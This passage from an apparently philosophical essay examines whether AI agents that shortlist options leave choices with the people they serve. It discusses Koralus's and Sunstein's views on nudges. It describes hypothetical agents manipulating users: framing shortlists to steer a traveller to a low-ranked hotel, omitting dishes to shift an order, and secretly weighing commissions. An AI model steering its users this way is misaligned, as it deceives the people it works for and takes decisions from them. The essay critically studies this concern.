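The rule works well for the printer paper. For the unconscious patient, it calls for human oversight because the stakes are high, but it doesn't specify whose. It would also keep an agent from choosing someone's vocation, because she can't fully state what she wants, nobody can easily check the result, and a mistake would be serious. But it would let the agent choose for her once it became good enough at predicting which career would suit her. On the participation view, better prediction wouldn't remove the objection.

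The birthday present is a simpler example of the gap. If the sister has sent her brother a list, her preferences are explicit, a program can check whether the scarf is the right one, and he can return it if it isn't. But he might still want to choose from the list himself. A developer could add a fourth question, whether the option would be worth less if the person hadn't selected it.

### Does a shortlist leave the choice with the person?

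Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest that, for decisions in the middle of their range, the agent draw up a shortlist and the person choose from it. This looks like a good compromise, since the person saves time and still makes the final decision.

Making the final choice may give a person little control over the outcome. Suppose a traveller has a fixed ranking of ten hotels and her agent shows her three. The agent can get her to book any hotel except her two least favourite by listing it with two she likes less. Even if she compares the options carefully and picks the best one on the list, she may end up in the hotel she ranks eighth.

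Menu effects give the agent further influence. The restaurant's second customer usually orders a curry from the full menu, but if the agent shortlists the pizza and one curry, she usually orders the pizza. The shortlist omits the second curry, whose presence on the menu she takes as a good sign. Neither list contains anything false or anything she dislikes.

The agent could correct this by adding that the restaurant also serves a lamb curry. Similarly, if it brings the apple guest one apple, it should mention that there is another in the basket. An agent that reports what it left out, and shows the rest on request, gives the person choosing much more control than one that shows only its three favourites. But the woman with the novel might have preferred not to hear about the concert, and the diner who panics at long menus is better off being offered two dishes and not hearing about the others.

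*Don't patronize me!* gives a reason not to judge a shortlist by how people feel about it. If letting people adjust an algorithm's result slightly is enough to make them accept it, a developer could satisfy many users by offering a choice that hardly affects what they get.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, discusses a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without changing the options they actually have. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. A shortlist is close to a nudge, because the traveller could still look up the other hotels. Koralus warns that if AI systems frame most of our choices, our priorities will come less and less from ourselves, in a kind of "autocomplete for life". Yet someone who refuses such help may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions and become less able to act effectively.

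The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, defends them partly by arguing that they are inevitable, since options must appear in some order and with some default. Koralus replies that wording makes little difference to many choices, and that settings nobody designed, such as the many old cities that grew up without a planner, differ from those a government built to steer people.

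This reply helps less with shortlists. An agent can't cut 400 hotels to three without some view of which ones matter. Koralus's distinction is still useful, because having to leave hotels out doesn't excuse every reason for leaving out a particular one. If the traveller set the criteria (under £150, quiet, near the station) and can check that the agent followed them, the shortlist carries out her decision. If the agent also weighed the commission each hotel pays, somebody else made part of the decision.

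Koralus would have AI systems ask questions that help people reach their own judgments, as Socrates did, instead of steering them towards an answer. This approach suits the woman choosing between medicine and philosophy. An agent could suggest careers she hadn't considered, ask how she imagines a bad week in each, and let her decide what she thinks. Its questions would still influence her, since asking only about salaries would make salaries seem important. But she can reply that she doesn't care about salaries, whereas she can't object if the agent leaves a career off the list without telling her.
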